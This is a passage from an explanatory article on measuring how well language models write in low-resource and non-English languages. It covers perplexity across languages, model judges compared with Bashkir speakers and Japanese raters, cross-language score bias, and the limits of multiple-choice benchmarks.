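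Bits per byte doesn't measure writing quality either. The three GPT-2 models share a tokeniser, and both scores rank GPT-2 medium first among them, but the speakers ranked it last. Only 27% of the tokens it generated were Bashkir. Both scores measure how well a model predicts existing Bashkir text, and a model can do this fairly well but still drift into other languages when it writes. The test also cut every text after 128 tokens, which left about 16 words for the GPT-2 models and 34 for YandexGPT. This made the comparison slightly uneven, because the first words of a text tend to be the hardest to predict.

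### Comparing perplexity across languages

Bits per byte is useful for comparisons within one language, but not between languages. A Russian letter takes two bytes and an unaccented English letter takes one, so the total bits for a Russian sentence are divided by more bytes, which makes the sentence look easier to predict.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tests several such measures on 50 small models. Each was trained on only one of ten languages, with one of five token-list sizes, and all the training texts were translations of each other. The models with the shortest token lists had the best perplexity, whatever the language. Chinese consistently had the worst bits per byte and bits per character because its sentences use few characters. Only a sentence's total surprise, which isn't divided by length, showed no significant link with the number of tokens, bytes or characters.

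Perplexity can be very misleading across languages. BLOOM, a multilingual model with documented training data, had its best perplexity in Russian, a language that barely appeared in that data, because its tokeniser broke the unfamiliar text into many small pieces. Total surprise per sentence instead ranked the languages in line with their share of the data.

The method compares the same sentences in different languages, so it needs good translations. In an English–German test, the ranking was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also recommends a per-sentence measure on translated text for comparisons between languages. However, Kunz's experiments suggest that models learn to predict translated text from translations in their training data. A model that learned Swahili largely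 from translations could therefore do well on translated sentences and worse on Swahili by native writers.

### Model judges and Bashkir speakers

A model judge is a language model that researchers use to score texts, usually from 1 to 5. It is cheap and can be used in any language the model can process. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 studies that used model judges in several languages or in a low-resource one. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human ratings or reference answers in at least one language, though not always the one where a check was most needed. One judge built for five languages had been compared with human judgments only in English. Ten studies used only GPT models as judges.

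Arabov and Khaybullina tested three open judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters against the Bashkir speakers' ratings of 100 texts.

| Criterion | Correlation between judges and speakers |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.46 |
| Coherence | 0.33 |
| Correctness of the Bashkir | 0.16 (not significant) |

The speakers agreed with one another about as well on correctness as on grammar, so the low figure for correctness can't come from careless human ratings. The model judges were trained mostly on Russian and English and probably couldn't distinguish real Bashkir words from plausible invented ones. Even the correlation for grammar may overstate their ability, because 69 of the 100 texts came from the GPT-2 models, whose Bashkir was much worse than that in the other texts, and a judge can get a fair correlation just by separating very bad texts from mediocre ones.

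The judges also used much less of the scale, with average scores for the six models ranging from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for the speakers. On correctness, the judges rated GPT-2 base slightly above YandexGPT (2.66 to 2.56), while the speakers rated YandexGPT far higher (3.82 to 2.33).

Arabov and Khaybullina report a second, less convincing reversal. When the judges chose between pairs of texts, Mistral won 53% of its comparisons and YandexGPT 44%, although the speakers clearly preferred YandexGPT. Neither model lost a comparison, so any comparison between the two must have ended in a tie. Mistral's lead comes from beating the weaker models slightly more often.

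These were small judges, and a leading model of 2026 might do better in Bashkir. Somebody would still have to check it against speakers.

### Non-native Japanese

Model judges detect differences better in languages with plenty of text, but their scores still fall in a narrow range. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails by learners of Japanese and versions of them rewritten by native speakers. Each of 1,536 Japanese raters read one email without knowing who wrote it and rated the writer from 1 to 5. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated the emails.

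The raters marked the learners down by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and 0.49 for warmth and trustworthiness. All six models also marked the learners down on all three. GPT-5.4's gap was close to the raters' on fluency, at 0.95, and slightly larger on status, at 0.62. The models' scores were generally higher than the raters' and closer together, and every model had a smaller gap on warmth than the raters did.

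The models also treated learners with different first languages differently, which the raters did not do to any significant extent. Such a judge can detect unidiomatic Japanese, which is useful for evaluating machine text. But in a comparison of human and machine writing, it may score learners below a model simply because the model's grammar is smoother.

### The same content in different languages

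A judge should give the same answer the same score in Hindi and in Italian. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight judges on professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages. Four judges were prompted to give a score from 1 to 5, and four were specially trained to score answers. On the five-point scale, average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to score highest, and English, French and Italian lowest. The specially trained judges tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text (a rank correlation of −0.81).

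So if a judge gives a model's Hindi 4.2 and its Italian 3.8, the difference may come entirely from the judge. Researchers can easily miss this problem because they usually test whether a judge prefers the better of two answers in the same language, and most judges did this well. One judge picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But with the same passing score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

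Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspect that judges are more generous when they are less certain. Greater uncertainty was associated with higher scores, but scores still differed by language after they controlled for it. They found the same pattern in GPT-4.1-mini and in a larger Qwen3 model. None of the languages they tested is as small as Bashkir, so it is unclear whether judges keep getting more generous as the amount of text in a language shrinks.

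*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found the opposite, with judges giving lower scores to answers in low-resource languages. The direction of the difference probably depends on the judge and the task, so a fixed adjustment to the scores can't correct for it. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on parallel texts, and neither a larger model nor multilingual training solved the problem. According to the 2026 review of model judges, the average agreement in that study was about 0.3 across 25 languages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

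Asking a judge to choose between two answers avoids the shifting scale, but the judge still has to understand the language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5.1, one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. The models did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some scored close to chance. When the question and only one of the answers were in English, most models favoured that answer, whether or not it was correct.

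The judges also tended to favour answers that were more predictable to them, though this explained only part of their preference for English. This tendency could bias style comparisons towards machine text, which is usually more predictable.

### Judges trained on damaged text

Because human ratings are scarce, some researchers deliberately make bad texts. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that damages a good answer in one of five ways and checks whether a judge prefers the original. The test needs no human ratings because the damage is designed to make the answer worse.

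Pokharel and Agrawal (2025), in *MTQ-Eval*, used damaged texts to train judges. They took 20 human-translated passages in each of 115 languages and made a bad copy of each by swapping three to six words. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, to prefer the right rating over the wrong one. They measured how well the ratings on new passages matched the correct answers, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

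| Model | High-resource languages, before → after | Low-resource languages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0.11 → 0.16 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.19 → 0.50 | 0.12 → 0.07 |

Aya improved greatly in the languages it already supported and got slightly worse in the others. In Zulu, Sinhala and at least eight other languages, its F1 score was 0.33, the score a program would get by giving every text the same rating. A model that judges text in a hundred languages can therefore be useless in many of them.

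Swapped words are also a poor stand-in for the faults of machine text. In Turkish, endings show each word's role in the sentence, so *çıktım evden* is still a normal way to say "I left the house". Pokharel and Agrawal acknowledge that shuffling may do little damage in agglutinative languages. A model writing Bashkir is more likely to produce wrong endings, invented words and Russian phrases, none of which appeared in the training examples. A better set of bad texts would contain mistakes that speakers have marked in machine output.

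### What developers report

AI companies often use MMMLU, a multiple-choice test that OpenAI released in 2024, to report how well a new model handles languages other than English. Professional translators produced versions of its 14,042 English questions, which cover 57 subjects, in 14 languages, including German, Korean, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The main figure is usually the share of correct answers averaged over the languages, so high scores in Spanish and French can hide a low score in Yoruba.

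Such a score is weak evidence of writing ability, because the model only has to choose one of four answers. It may understand a Swahili question well enough to choose correctly but be unable to write a natural paragraph in Swahili. Some models seem to reason in something close to English, which would not hurt their scores but might well affect their prose. The questions are also translations, so they test how a model handles translated language.

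In the Bashkir study, GPT-2 medium and Mistral did almost equally well at deciding whether an article was news or analysis (macro F1 of 0.70 and 0.71), but speakers rated their writing 1.36 and 2.52. A harder task with 19 categories did separate the two models, at 0.12 and 0.29. So whether a test with fixed answers agrees with speakers' ratings depends on the task, and the score alone doesn't show whether they agree.

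Some tests, such as KMMLU for Korean and CMMLU for Chinese, contain questions written for one country. *Apples to Apples?* cites evidence that scores on these tests match people's preferences better than scores on translated tests. But the tests differ in difficulty, so scores of 80% in Korean and 80% in Chinese aren't equivalent.

Grammar tests come closer to measuring writing. MultiBLiMP checks whether a model gives the correct sentence of a pair a higher probability than one with an agreement error, such as a verb that doesn't match its subject. The number of pairs ranges from 7 in Gujarati to 4,615 in Old Russian, so a Gujarati score means almost nothing. Chinese verbs don't change with the subject, so subject–verb agreement can't be tested in Chinese.
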